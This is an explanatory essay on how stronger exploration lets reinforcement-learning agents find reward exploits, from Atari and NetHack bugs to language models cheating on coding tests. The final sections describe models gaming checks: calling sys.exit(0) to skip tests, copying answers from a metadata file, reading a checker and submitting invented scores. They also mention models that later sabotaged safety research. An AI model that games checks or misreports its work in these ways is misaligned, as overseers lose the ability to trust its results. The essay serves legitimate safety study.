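Amin and colleagues distinguish bonuses based on counts from bonuses based on prediction errors. Random network distillation is a widely used example of the second kind. It starts with a neural network $f$ whose parameters are random and never change. A second network, $\hat f$, learns to predict the first one's output on the observations that the agent meets, and the intrinsic reward is the squared error:

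$$i(s)=\lVert \hat f(s)-f(s)\rVert^2.$$

The output of $f$ has no meaning in itself, but $\hat f$ can reproduce it only after training on similar observations. The error is therefore small where the agent has often been and large where it hasn't. The method doesn't need a count or a density model.

Other methods reward the agent when a model wrongly predicts the result of its actions. The Intrinsic Curiosity Module predicts features of the next observation, using features it learns by predicting which action led from one observation to the next. *Incentivizing Exploration In Reinforcement Learning With Deep Predictive Models* (2015) tested an earlier bonus of this kind on 14 Atari games and reported significantly faster learning than with epsilon-greedy. In one case, the model predicted the effects of resurfacing badly, so resurfacing earned a high bonus and the agent learned to do it in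 time. When the environment changed too much for the model to keep up, almost every state earned the same bonus, so the bonus no longer guided the agent.

Bellemare and colleagues point out that methods based on predicting what happens next can't in general have guarantees like those for counts. These methods may still be particularly good at finding bugs. A bug makes the environment do something that ordinary play never shows, such as the blinking platforms in Q*bert, and a model trained on ordinary play will predict it badly. The agent then gets intrinsic reward for triggering the bug even before the bug yields any points. An exploit with no reward along the way is harder to find, and the intrinsic reward removes some of that protection if the exploit's first effects are visible.

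### The flowers in Pokémon Red

An intrinsic reward can also be exploited. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play Pokémon Red, a long adventure game in which rewards are rare. His first reward function stored reduced copies of the screens the agent had seen. At each step, if the current screen had no close match among them, the function rewarded the agent and stored the new screen.

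At first this worked well, and the agent quickly learned to leave the starting room and go outdoors. Then it stayed in one part of the first town, where the water and flowers were animated and characters walked about. Their combinations kept producing screens unlike any in the collection. Ten elements that move independently, with four positions each, can produce over a million different screens, and watching them was much easier than travelling to the next town.

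This was a full reward exploit, and it did not require a long, exact sequence of actions. Researchers call the general difficulty the noisy TV problem, after an agent that never leaves a television showing random images because each image is new. Methods that reward an agent for failing to predict its next observation are especially vulnerable, because random changes remain unpredictable however long the agent watches.

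Whidden raised the threshold for novelty so that the animations no longer counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. The higher threshold should also make the agent less likely to detect small changes that do matter, some of which could be the first steps of an exploit. Dharna and colleagues note that the trap required a reward for novelty, random animation, and an agent that observed raw pixels. An agent that registered only the presence of flowers would not have been trapped by the animation, but it might have found another source of endless novelty in what it did register.

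A trap like this can delay the discovery of a remote exploit, since an agent that watches flowers isn't trying anything else. It's poor protection, because it also keeps the agent from the task. A designer who notices the problem will fix it, and the agent will resume exploring and could again find remote exploits.

### How much the bonuses help in practice

Researchers often introduced a new bonus together with a better learning method or longer training, which made it hard to tell what had helped. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) therefore tested several bonuses on the same agent, Rainbow, a stronger successor to DQN. They trained each version for 200 million frames and tuned the bonuses on Montezuma's Revenge. Epsilon fell from 1 to 0.01 over the first million frames, both in the versions with a bonus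 and in the one that used only epsilon-greedy.

On Montezuma's Revenge, epsilon-greedy alone did poorly. The other methods consistently reached 2,500 points, and the pseudo-counts from 2016 reached 5,000, as good as the more recent bonuses. Ostrovski, Bellemare and colleagues (2017) had used a much more advanced density model for pseudo-counts, but the simple model was competitive in this comparison. The test was less fair to random network distillation, because Taïga and colleagues used only its bonus, without other techniques that had been critical to its published results.

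The advantage largely disappeared in other games. In five of six games known for difficult exploration, the bonuses did about as well as epsilon-greedy, and in one of them, Gravitar, epsilon-greedy was clearly better than the other methods. On games where exploration is easy, pseudo-counts usually lowered the score, while random network distillation and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module only matched epsilon-greedy. A bonus changes what the agent is rewarded for, which can distract it when ordinary reward is already plentiful.

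Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2021) extended the comparison to the whole Atari collection in *On Bonus-Based Exploration Methods in the Arcade Learning Environment*, the longer version of the study. They again found that bonuses gave no meaningful gain over epsilon-greedy outside Montezuma's Revenge, even after tuning the bonuses for easy games. Training for a billion frames instead of 200 million didn't help any of the methods on the hard games.

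Adding a bonus therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent will find every remote exploit. The lock is ideal for counting because its state shows exactly how far the agent has got, wrong keys lead nowhere, and there are only 180 things to try. Most Atari games are less orderly, and so are most environments in which a designer would worry about exploits. If an environment has many new states and most are irrelevant, an agent can spend its whole training on them without coming near the exploit.

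The same results are less reassuring about epsilon-greedy. Researchers had classed several of these games as hard to explore because DQN with epsilon-greedy scored badly on them. Rainbow, also with epsilon-greedy, did as well as agents with a bonus, and Taïga and colleagues suggest that better credit assignment may explain the progress. A stronger learner can learn more from the few rewards that random exploration finds. It may therefore learn an exploit that an older agent never did, even if the designer doesn't change the exploration rule.

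It's less clear why 800 million additional frames made no difference to the agents with a bonus. One possible reason is a problem called detachment. A bonus fades along a route as the agent travels it, including the parts it has to cross again to reach anything new. If the agent is then drawn elsewhere, it may have no incentive left to return to where it stopped.

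## Archives and returning to earlier states

Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, illustrate detachment with an agent that starts every episode between two mazes. By chance it enters the west maze first, where it collects a bonus for each new stretch and learns to get halfway through. Then a few random actions take it into the east maze, which it explores completely. The first half of the west maze now yields almost no bonus, and later training has probably overwritten what the network had learned about the route. The unexplored half still offers a large bonus, but nothing leads the agent back to it.

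They call a second failure derailment. A bonus gives the agent a reason to return to a promising state, but the agent still relies on random actions or parameter noise to find anything new, and this noise also disturbs the return. In the earlier example of one odd move after 100 exact moves of ordinary play, an agent with $\epsilon=0.1$ performed the exploit about once in 3.7 million episodes. The odd move accounts for a factor of 180, and derailment accounts for the remaining factor of about 20,000, even when the agent knows the route perfectly.

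Both failures help keep a remote exploit undiscovered. Go-Explore, which Stanley and Clune announced in 2018, removes both failures by storing the states it has visited and returning to them without noise.

### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore groups similar game screens into cells. It turns each screen grey, shrinks it to 11 by 8 pixels and keeps only eight shades, so screens that differ only in small details fall into the same cell. The archive begins with the cell of the opening screen. For each cell, it stores the actions that led there, a saved game state, the score so far and the length of the route.

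The program then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a cell from the archive at random, with a preference for cells it has rarely seen or chosen.
2. It returns to that cell without any random deviation, by loading the saved game.
3. It takes random actions for up to 100 training frames, which are the frames at which the agent can act. At each one, it repeats the previous action with a probability of 95 per cent.
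4. It adds every new cell to the archive. If it has reached a known cell with a higher score, or with the same score by a shorter route, it replaces the stored route and saved game.

The first step deals with detachment. In Montezuma's Revenge, the chance of picking a cell is proportional to roughly

$$1+\frac{0.1}{\sqrt{n_{\text{chosen}}}}+\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{n_{\text{seen}}}},$$

where the two counts record how often the program has chosen the cell and how often it has seen it. A small constant under each root keeps the result finite when a count is zero. A cell that the program has seen once and never chosen gets a weight of about 4.5, while a heavily used cell gets about 1. No weight ever reaches zero, so the program can always resume a route that it left unfinished.

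The second step deals with derailment, and exploration happens in the third step. In 100 frames, the program makes only about six new random draws and holds each action for about 20 frames on average. This resembles Dabney and colleagues' action-repeating rule and uses no neural network. Go-Explore is still a directed method, because a record of past visits determines where the random actions begin.

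The search produces lists of actions, which fail as soon as the game departs slightly from the saved version. So Ecoffet and colleagues train a policy in a second phase, using the backward algorithm. The algorithm starts the agent near the end of a successful route and trains it with PPO until it scores at least as much from there as the stored route did. It then moves the starting point a little earlier and repeats the process until the agent can play from the beginning. In this phase, the game starts after a random delay and sometimes repeats the previous action instead of taking the one the agent chose, so the policy has to cope with variation.

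Within 1.2 billion game frames, 57 of 100 searches solved the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, and the average search visited 35 rooms. Policies trained on the routes found by the searches averaged 43,763 points, compared with 34,900 for human experts. When the cells instead recorded the player's position, room, level and keys, the trained policies averaged 666,474 points.

### A sum instead of a product

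Without an archive, a random agent needs about 3.6 trillion attempts on average to open the ten-stage lock. Now suppose the program saves the game whenever a key fits and resumes from there after a mistake. It needs 18 tries on average for the first stage, another 18 for the second, and so on, for a total of 180. In general, if $p_i$ is the chance of taking the right action at stage $i$, the expected number of tries falls from

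$$\prod_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{p_i}\qquad\text{to}\qquad\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{1}{p_i}.$$

For the twelve keys that overwrite the score, saving reduces the average number of attempts from about $10^{15}$ to 216. Even if each key had only the 1 in 180 chance it has under epsilon-greedy, saving would reduce the average from $10^{27}$ to 2,160.

These figures assume that the program always resumes from the furthest stage. If it chose evenly among all the stages in its archive, it would waste many tries on early ones but still open the ten-stage lock after about 1,000 tries.

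The agent's actions are as random as before, and it may try the same wrong key several times. The protection came from having to start again after every mistake, and with a saved game the agent no longer has to. With each square saved, the 50-square chain takes 100 random moves on average instead of 2.3 quadrillion.

An archive, like a count bonus, helps little if the screen looks the same after each of the twelve keys. All twelve stages then share one cell, so the agent has to enter the whole sequence in a single burst.

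Ecoffet and colleagues met this difficulty in Pitfall, an Atari game in which many states look almost identical but differ in important ways. Their search visited 22 rooms and found no reward when it used shrunken screens as cells, but it reached all 255 rooms when the cells included the room number and the player's position. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) describes a later version that adjusts the resolution of the cells automatically during the search. That version averaged 6,945 points in Pitfall without any game-specific knowledge, so a search that misses an exploit because of poor cells may find it after a fairly modest improvement to them.

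A robot experiment in the 2021 paper compares Go-Explore's archive with a count bonus. A simulated arm had to pick up an object and put it on a particular shelf, and was rewarded only if it succeeded. Two of the four possible shelves had latched doors. PPO on its own found no reward in a billion frames. PPO with a count bonus found none in two billion, although it counted visits to the same cells that Go-Explore used. Go-Explore, using random actions, found successful routes for every shelf within 20 million frames.

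The bonus agents received intrinsic reward for touching the object but never learned to grip it reliably, which Ecoffet and colleagues attribute to derailment. These agents had no saved states to load, so the comparison measures the combined effect of the archive and the resets. It still shows that recording which states are new can be far less effective when the agent cannot return to them.

### The treasure room curse

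The last room of each level in Montezuma's Revenge contains gems worth 1,000 points each. Normally, the game moves the player to the next level after a while, but a specific series of actions prevents this and lets the player stay and collect new gems indefinitely. This bug, called the "treasure room curse", was little known, although an online list of Atari secrets already included it.

In 51 of the 57 searches that solved the first level, the highest-scoring route used the bug. The search budget was 1.2 billion game frames, or 300 million decisions. By the earlier formula, uniformly random play would on average complete one exact sequence of about seven actions in that many decisions. The treasure room is at the end of a 24-room level, and reaching it takes far more than seven well-chosen moves, even though many of the moves need not be exact.

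The rule for updating the archive probably made the exploit more common. When the program collects another gem and reaches a known cell with a higher score, it replaces the saved game for that cell. The next search from that cell starts with the extra points, so the program only has to trigger the bug once and can then accumulate gems over many separate searches.

The searches with game-specific cells solved nine levels on average, so they had many more opportunities to trigger the bug, but none of their highest-scoring routes used it. Ecoffet and colleagues had made a cell ten times less likely to be chosen for each level it was behind the furthest one reached, so the program kept moving on instead of returning to old treasure rooms. Better exploration doesn't necessarily lead to more reward exploits if the designer can describe progress in a way that the exploit doesn't satisfy.

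A different flaw kept scores from exceeding a million. It was a bug in the Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers use to train agents on Atari games. Ecoffet and colleagues fixed it for the 2021 paper so they could compare their agents with the human record of 1.2 million points in Montezuma's Revenge. Their best policies then averaged 1,731,645.

The best previous average under the same test conditions was 11,618, so earlier agents were far below the limit in this game. The bug withholds points instead of awarding them, so it is not a reward exploit. But either kind of flaw in an environment may have no effect on any agent until one becomes good enough to reach it.

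### Copying the most promising attempt

*Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization* (Mhammedi and Cohan, 2026) introduces Go-With-Uncertainty (GowU), a method that runs many copies of the game at once and repeatedly replaces the less promising ones with duplicates of the best. It uses neither cells nor a permanent archive.

For Montezuma's Revenge, GowU runs 128 copies in four groups of 32. In each round, every copy picks a random action and mostly repeats it for 5 to 15 steps, with a 20 per cent chance at each step of a fresh random choice. A copy stops early if it earns a reward. The program then picks the surviving copy with the highest score in each group as the winner. If several copies tie, it picks the one whose screen is least familiar, as estimated by random network distillation. Copies that have lost a life jump to the winner's state, and the others continue from where they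 are.

After 10 to 20 rounds, every copy in a group jumps to the group's current winner. If the group's best score is behind the overall best, the copies jump to the overall winner instead, so a discovery in one group soon spreads to the rest. If every copy in a group dies in the same round, each returns to a state saved one to three rounds earlier. This gives the group another chance at an obstacle without restarting the game.

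The lock shows why copying is so effective. Suppose 128 copies stand at the first stage and each tries a random key. The chance that all of them miss is

$$\left(\frac{17}{18}\right)^{128}\approx 0.0007.$$

If at least one succeeds, the program moves all 128 copies to the second stage, where the chance that they all fail is again 0.0007. Over ten stages, these chances add up to less than 1 per cent, so the group almost always opens the lock after trying 1,280 keys. Mhammedi and Cohan describe the general effect as turning a product of chances of success into a sum of chances of failure.

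Their example is a branching tree in which one path leads deeper than any other. A lone random walker takes the right branch at all $D$ levels with probability $2^{-D}$. With $B$ copies, the chance of ever losing the path is at most $D e^{-cB}$ for some positive constant $c$, so the number of copies needed grows only with the logarithm of the depth. This works because two-thirds of the copies on wrong branches die at each step, while those on the right branch survive.

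Some trees lack this property. Mhammedi and Cohan note that for any fixed search strategy, there is a tree that forces it to do exponential work. An exploit could remain hard to find if wrong branches survived as long as the right one and looked just as new.

To test what the familiarity estimate contributes, Mhammedi and Cohan replaced it with a random choice among the surviving copies. In eight runs of Montezuma's Revenge, this version did not complete the first level. It still had saved states, duplicates and the ability to go back, so these were not enough by themselves.

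In the lock, only a copy that has made progress survives, so survival is a good sign of progress. In Montezuma's Revenge, a copy that stands still on a safe platform also survives, so choosing randomly among survivors probably wastes much of the search. UCT, a tree-search method that plans inside the game software, had also scored zero on this game. An agent that can reset may therefore still miss a remote exploit if it doesn't use resets to seek out unfamiliar states.

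With the estimate in place, GowU averaged 98,249 points across 100 searches of 400 million frames each. Policies trained on the resulting routes averaged 196,312, and the worst training run averaged 130,501. Unlike the first version of Go-Explore, GowU searched while the game randomly repeated some actions, so it did not need an environment that always responded the same way.

### An undocumented bug in the middle room

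During these searches, Mhammedi and Cohan found a previously undocumented bug in Montezuma's Revenge. Each level has a middle room with a torch, a rope and a rolling skull. If the player is carrying a key, jumps left from the rope and touches the platform where the skull rolls, the game takes the key and awards points as if the player had used it properly. Because the key in the first room reappears after a while, the player can fetch it and repeat the jump indefinitely.

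This exploit is a loop, like the boat's circling in CoastRunners, but a single pass through it is much harder to discover. The player has to collect a key, carry it to the right room and make an unusual jump from the rope. An agent that never collects the key cannot trigger the bug, so DQN's score of zero on this game did not show whether the middle room was safe.

Researchers had used Montezuma's Revenge to test exploration for about a decade. Their agents may have triggered the bug without anyone noticing, since a reward for using up a key looks ordinary in a record of scores. Either way, years of training had not shown that the game was free of exploits.

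GowU is particularly likely to get caught in such a loop because it ranks copies by score first and familiarity second. When one copy earns points from the bug, it moves ahead of the others, and the program soon brings every group to that copy's state. By then, that copy is the best placed to score from the bug again. Mhammedi and Cohan found that the loop kept the search in the same level and prevented further exploration, so they had to stop the program from using it.

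### Returning without a saved game

Both methods need to restore an earlier state. An agent that learns directly in the world can't do this, because nobody can undo a broken vase, a payment or a conversation with a person. Poor exploration may therefore offer more protection there than in a simulator. But designers often train agents in simulators, because agents need a lot of experience and can do damage while they learn. Most simulators can save and restore their state.

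If the environment responds the same way every time, the agent can return to a stored state without a saved game by starting again and replaying the actions that led there. Replaying raises the average number of key presses for the ten-stage lock from 180 to 990, still a tiny fraction of what random search needs. In Montezuma's Revenge, using saved games let Go-Explore skip at least nine-tenths of the steps that replaying would have taken.

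Mhammedi and Cohan point out that language models suit their method especially well. If the environment consists only of text, the program can return to an earlier point by restoring the text as it stood then. Restoring the text would not undo actions the model had taken through outside tools, such as sending a message.

Ecoffet and colleagues built a version of Go-Explore for environments that respond differently each time. It returns to earlier states using a policy trained to reach a given cell. Distant goals are hard to learn, so the program guides the agent along the best stored route one cell at a time. The agent receives a small reward for reaching each intermediate cell and a larger one for reaching the last. It can skip ahead if it reaches a later cell on the route, so it doesn't have to reproduce every step exactly.

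After the return, the program explores with random actions half the time and otherwise gives the policy further goals, including neighbouring cells that are not yet in the archive. At first the two methods discovered new cells at about the same rate. Over all of training, the policy found about four times as many cells as the random actions did, because it could reuse skills it had already learned. With game-specific cells, this version averaged 97,728 points in Montezuma's Revenge and 20,093 in Pitfall without loading any saved games.

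Returning by policy takes more steps and can fail, since the agent may get lost on the way. But the scores show that a designer can't rely on the absence of resets to keep remote states out of reach. The intermediate rewards largely replace the saved game, because they let the agent learn a long route in short pieces.

### Between discovery and training

Go-Explore's two-phase version searches for routes first and then trains policies on them, so an exploit found in the search can be removed before a policy learns to use it. The search with shrunken screens found the treasure room curse in most of its successful runs, and Ecoffet and colleagues removed the routes that used it before training any policies. A player under the curse cannot leave the room, so they discarded every route that ended on a lower level than the highest in the archive.

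Mhammedi and Cohan intervened earlier. Whenever a copy earned points, their program compared part of the screen with stored pictures of the middle room and checked for a sudden movement near the rope. If it found both a match and a movement, it treated the copy as dead and replaced it with a duplicate of one that had not used the bug. This prevented copies that used the bug from winning the competition between copies and kept the bug out of the routes used for training.

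They dealt with the treasure room curse differently. When they tested a trained policy, they discarded any attempt that collected 30 or more consecutive rewards of exactly 1,000 points. This kept the exploit from inflating the published scores, but the policies may still have learned it.

All these filters depended on someone recognising the exploit and finding a reliable sign of it. That was fairly easy in a well-understood game, where an endless supply of gems immediately looks wrong. A less obvious exploit could enter the training data as a good solution. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest using such searches to find bugs in simulators before release, and a designer could audit a reward the same way.

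People may disagree about what to filter even when the mechanism is known. Some of GowU's highest-scoring policies learned to walk back and forth between the first room and the one next to it, waiting for the key to reappear, instead of fetching keys from distant rooms. Mhammedi and Cohan regard this as a feature of the game, since some levels can't be completed without waiting for that key, so it isn't clearly a reward exploit. But it shows that a repetitive shortcut can survive the second phase and become part of a policy when nobody removes it.

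With ordinary training, a policy might need trillions of attempts to repeat a sequence that the search found once. The backward algorithm makes this much easier by using the stored route to teach the agent the sequence a few actions at a time, starting from the end. A single discovery may therefore be enough to teach an exploit, although the method isn't completely dependable. In Ecoffet and colleagues' tests on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge, it succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts with one route to learn from and in all five attempts with ten.

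Some discoveries can't become reliable behaviour. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine an agent that must cross a busy highway. In a simulator where the cars always move the same way, the search will eventually find a perfectly timed dash between them, which is shorter than the safe route over a bridge. Once the traffic varies, no policy can repeat the dash safely. An exploit that depends on such exact timing might disappear in the second phase, but one that tolerates small variations would not.

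The version that uses a policy to return to earlier states trains that policy while the archive grows, partly by imitating stored routes. A newly found exploit can therefore enter training before anyone has looked at it. To prevent this, a designer would need an automatic filter that already recognised the exploit, or would have to stop training to inspect the archive.

Strong exploration can also reduce the number of exploits a designer creates. Ecoffet and colleagues point out that attempts to write a dense reward, which the agent receives for many small steps towards a goal, are a common cause of reward hacking. In the robot experiment, Go-Explore needed only a reward for putting the object on the right shelf, so the researchers didn't have to guess how to score reaching, gripping and lifting. An agent that explored poorly might never have learned the task from that reward, and its designer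 would probably have had to add intermediate rewards that it could exploit.

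## Human knowledge as a guide to exploits

A count bonus or an archive records what the agent itself has tried. People have left a far larger record of what works, in text, video and code, and an agent that learns from it can make sensible guesses about situations it has never encountered. The agent may still choose actions at random, but sampling from a policy that imitates people is much more likely than uniform sampling to produce a long, purposeful series of actions, and some of these series end in an exploit.

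### Hallucinating the goal in NetHack

NetHack is a 1987 dungeon game with hundreds of kinds of monsters and a different dungeon in every game. In one test, a learning agent receives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character several levels down. Before 2023, no method had made meaningful progress on this task without human demonstrations.

Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, gave the agent human knowledge through its reward. The game often displays a short message about what has just happened, such as "The door opens." They had Llama 2, a language model, compare pairs of these messages and choose the one that suggested better play. From its choices, they trained a small network to give every message $m$ a score $r(m)$, so that the probability of preferring $m_1$ to $m_2$ was

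$$\frac{e^{r(m_1)}}{e^{r(m_1)}+e^{r(m_2)}}.$$

The agent then learned by PPO from the task's reward plus an intrinsic reward of $r(m)/N(m)^{\beta}$, where $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode and $\beta$ sets how fast the reward fades. Messages that scored below a threshold received no intrinsic reward. Dividing by $N(m)^{\beta}$ makes this partly a count bonus, but Llama 2's preferences determine which new messages are rewarded. Random network distillation, which rewards novelty without any such preferences, made no progress on this task.

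With both rewards, the agent succeeded in about 30 per cent of episodes (Dharna and colleagues report 40 per cent), yet it almost never left the first level. It survived for thousands of turns until it met a yellow mold, a monster whose body contains a hallucinogen. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, and while the hallucination lasted, monsters looked like other monsters. The agent stayed near one of them without attacking, and when that monster happened to look like the Oracle, the software recorded a success.

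An agent trained on the task's reward alone did not find this exploit, and according to Dharna and colleagues, neither had earlier algorithms. Poor exploration seems unlikely to find it, because it takes a long series of actions, most of which have nothing to do with the Oracle. But the agent that found it didn't have to do so all at once. The intrinsic reward taught that agent to fight and survive, which probably brought it to yellow molds fairly often, and eating a corpse takes only a few more actions. The last stage can also happen by luck. If the hallucination picks evenly from 400 kinds of monster every turn, a given monster has about a 22 per cent chance of looking like the Oracle at least once in 100 turns.

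Llama 2 only compared messages and never saw the agent's actions, so it did not suggest the exploit. Klissarov and colleagues call the result "misalignment by composition", because each reward alone led to acceptable behaviour but the two together led to the exploit. When they reworded Llama 2's instructions with little change in meaning, the agent went down into the dungeon and looked for the real Oracle. A designer who supplies general knowledge of a game can therefore help an agent find an exploit without knowing that it exists, and could hardly tell from the wording whether this will happen.

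### Phantom items in Minecraft

*Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022) describes an agent that learned to play Minecraft, an open-ended building game, from online videos of people playing. The videos show the screen but not which keys the players pressed, so the OpenAI researchers trained a network on a small set of labelled recordings to infer the player's action from consecutive frames. They used this network to label the online videos, then trained the agent to imitate the players.

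The agent uses a mouse and keyboard and acts 20 times a second. Even a crafting table, a basic item, takes a proficient player about 970 consecutive actions. If each action had only two options and every action had to be right, a uniformly random agent would succeed once in $10^{292}$ attempts. Real play tolerates far more mistakes than that, but reinforcement learning from scratch still couldn't learn to make a table. The agent that had learned from videos could make one before receiving any reward.

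The researchers then trained this agent further with reinforcement learning and rewarded it for obtaining items. Dharna and colleagues describe the exploit it learned. If a player clicks on an item in the recipe book and closes the inventory before the game has filled the crafting grid, the item shows up in the inventory, although the player hasn't made it and can't use it. The reward function counted these items, so the agent collected them. The exploit is very close to ordinary crafting, because the videos had already taught the agent to open the inventory and choose a recipe, and random sampling only had to make it close the inventory too soon.

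The phantom items kept the agent from earning later rewards, because it needs a real crafting table to make a pickaxe. Another version of the agent did not get stuck using them. It had learned from the first few minutes of games, when players reliably gather wood and make simple tools, and the researchers suspected that it was more likely to craft properly from the start. Once an agent often reaches the better tools, phantom items lower its total reward and it abandons them.

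Human knowledge made both the exploit and the intended task easier to reach, and the outcome depended on which the agent learned first. Knowing the task better protected the Minecraft agent because the exploit earned less than the task in the long run. It would not have given the NetHack agent a reason to abandon its exploit, since hallucinating the Oracle earned the full reward.

### What a language model is likely to propose

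A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In training, it usually samples each token from the probabilities it assigns, with a temperature as in softmax sampling. This exploration is undirected because the sampling procedure keeps no record of earlier rollouts. But the probabilities come from a network that has learned from a vast amount of human text.

If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and all are equally likely, a particular command of ten tokens has a chance of $A^{-k}$, or 1 in $10^{50}$. The chance that a language model writes the command $y_1,\dots,y_k$ after a prompt $x$ is instead

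$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{k}\pi(y_t\mid x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Each token's probability depends on the tokens before it, and most of these probabilities can be close to one. For example, one exploit in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) is the Python command `sys.exit(0)`, which ends a program before any of its tests has run. People often write this command, so once a model has begun it, the rest is easy to predict, but using it at this point in the program is unusual. If the first token of a ten-token exploit has a chance of 1 in 1,000 and each of the other nine has a chance of 90 per cent, the whole exploit has a chance of about 1 in 2,600.

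Different commands can also have the same effect. A Python program can stop itself in several ways, and a model can describe its plan in many ways before it writes the code. The chance of finding an exploit is the sum of the chances of all these variants. An exploit that seems to require one exact string of tokens may therefore be reachable through many different strings.

Temperature considerably changes how often a model makes rare choices. If a model gives one of two options a 1 in 1,000 chance, a temperature of 0.7 reduces this to about 1 in 19,000, and a temperature of 1.3 raises it to about 1 in 200. A designer could lower the temperature to make exploits rarer, but this would also suppress unusual good solutions.

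Suppose the model proposes a working exploit in 1 of every 100,000 rollouts. A training run with 10,000 groups of 64 rollouts has 640,000 in total, so the expected number of exploits is

$$640{,}000\times\frac{1}{100{,}000}=6.4,$$

and the chance of at least one is about 99.8 per cent. With uniformly random tokens, the same run would have practically no chance of producing even one particular ten-token command. The expected number depends on how often the model proposes the exploit, which a designer can't work out from the length of the command or the size of the vocabulary.

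### One success among 64 rollouts

Many developers train language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same problem several times and the training method compares the attempts. In the usual form, a rollout with reward $R_i$ receives the advantage

$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R)}{\operatorname{std}(R)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. Training makes the tokens in a rollout more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative.

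Suppose that 63 of 64 rollouts fail and earn nothing, and the remaining one uses an exploit and earns 1. The mean is $1/64$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{63}/64$, so the exploit's advantage is

$$\frac{63/64}{\sqrt{63}/64}=\sqrt{63}\approx 7.9.$$

Each failure has an advantage of about −0.13. Without division by the standard deviation, the exploit's advantage would be only 0.98, so the normalisation gives a lone success about eight times as much weight. The normalised advantage does not depend on the size of the reward, so an exploit that earned 0.01 while every other rollout earned nothing would also have an advantage of 7.9.

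When $k$ of the 64 rollouts in a group succeed, GRPO gives each success an advantage of $\sqrt{(64-k)/k}$. If 31 rollouts solve the problem properly and one uses an exploit for the same reward, all 32 have an advantage of 1, and training strengthens the proper solution far more often than the exploit. An exploit's advantage is largest on problems that the model can't otherwise solve, where a single success has an advantage of $\sqrt{63} \approx 7.9$. If no rollout in a group earns anything, every advantage is zero, so GRPO doesn't reinforce an exploit that the model never samples.

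How soon the model starts using the exploit regularly depends on how much each success raises the exploit's probability. At 1 in 100,000, the first success takes 100,000 rollouts on average. If each success doubled the probability, the second would take another 50,000, the third another 25,000, and so on. The model would be using the exploit regularly after about 200,000 rollouts, less than a third of the training run. If each success raised the probability by only a tenth, the total would be about 1.1 million, which is longer than the whole run. Developers often penalise the model for moving away from its starting point, and updates on other problems can also weaken what it has learned, so a handful of successes does not always lead to regular use.

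### Telling the model about the exploit

Some experiments deliberately give models knowledge of an exploit. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (November 2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models with reinforcement learning on coding tasks whose tests could be cheated. Jose and Stastny explain that the researchers put hints about the exploits in the model's instructions, and in other experiments first trained the model on synthetic documents about reward hacking. The models that learned to cheat later did worse things in other tests, including sabotaging safety research.

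The researchers supplied the exploits, so their study is evidence about what can happen after discovery, not about how often a model would have found the exploits unaided.

Jose and Stastny measured how much faster a model learns to cheat when it has read about cheating. They used GRPO to train Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests. A correct program fails these tests, so the model can earn the reward only by cheating, for instance by calling `sys.exit(0)` or writing the expected answers into the program.

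Before this training, some models learned from about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses in their tests. Nearly all of these runs were cheating after 10 to 15 training steps, or 40 to 60 problems. They learned to cheat faster and more reliably than runs without the documents, even though the runs without them had hints about the exploits in their instructions.

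The documents described the exploits and also approved of them. Jose and Stastny expect that the description and the approval each made cheating more likely, but their comparison can't separate the two effects. Anthropic has used a design that could help, with one set of documents about a fictional Claude that often hacks its reward and another about a Claude that never does. Both sets discuss reward hacking in general terms, so any difference between the resulting models would have to come from what the documents report about Claude rather than from the mention of reward hacking.

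Ordinary training text also describes reward exploits, from the boat in CoastRunners to tricks for passing software tests. Pretraining can therefore teach a model particular exploits as well as the idea of reward that Turner mentioned in 2025. Each published example could make the next model a little more likely to try that exploit.

### Reading the checker

A model doesn't need to have read about an exploit if it can work one out from the files it can access. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 language models as agents that could read and write files, run commands and use Python. Every task had an honest solution, but the agent could also find shortcuts as it worked.

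One task was to search a 50-megabyte log for records that met certain conditions, which takes about eight commands when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 got the answers in two commands by listing the folder's contents and copying from a metadata file that was not in the task description. Another task was to train a machine-learning model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero read the script that checked submissions, concluded that the script never opened the trained model, and submitted invented scores and an empty file.

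Neither agent had to try many possibilities. People had named the files and written the checker so that other people would understand them, and a model that has learned from such material can predict what a metadata folder contains or what a checker will accept. Similarly, the agent at the lock would not need to try the keys if it could read the code that decides which ones fit. Models that displayed their reasoning gave an explicit rationale there for 72 per cent of their exploits, often describing the exploit as a sensible way to save time.

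Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on examples of good answers, used an exploit 0.6 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 0.1 to 2.6 per cent). DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning, used one 13.9 per cent of the time (10.0 to 18.5 per cent). The difference appeared in all four families of tasks.

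The two models differ in all their training after pretraining, so Thaman treats the comparison as observational, not as proof that reinforcement learning caused the difference. The result fits Finnveden's concern that many small exploits could teach a model a general habit of looking for whatever earns reward. But the benchmark doesn't show which exploits R1-Zero encountered in training, so another explanation, such as the lack of examples of honest work, remains possible.

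Even the lower rate would be high in a training run. If a model exploits a task in 0.6 per cent of its rollouts, about a third of groups of 64 rollouts contain at least one exploit. The designer then can't expect poor exploration to help prevent the exploit from being reinforced.

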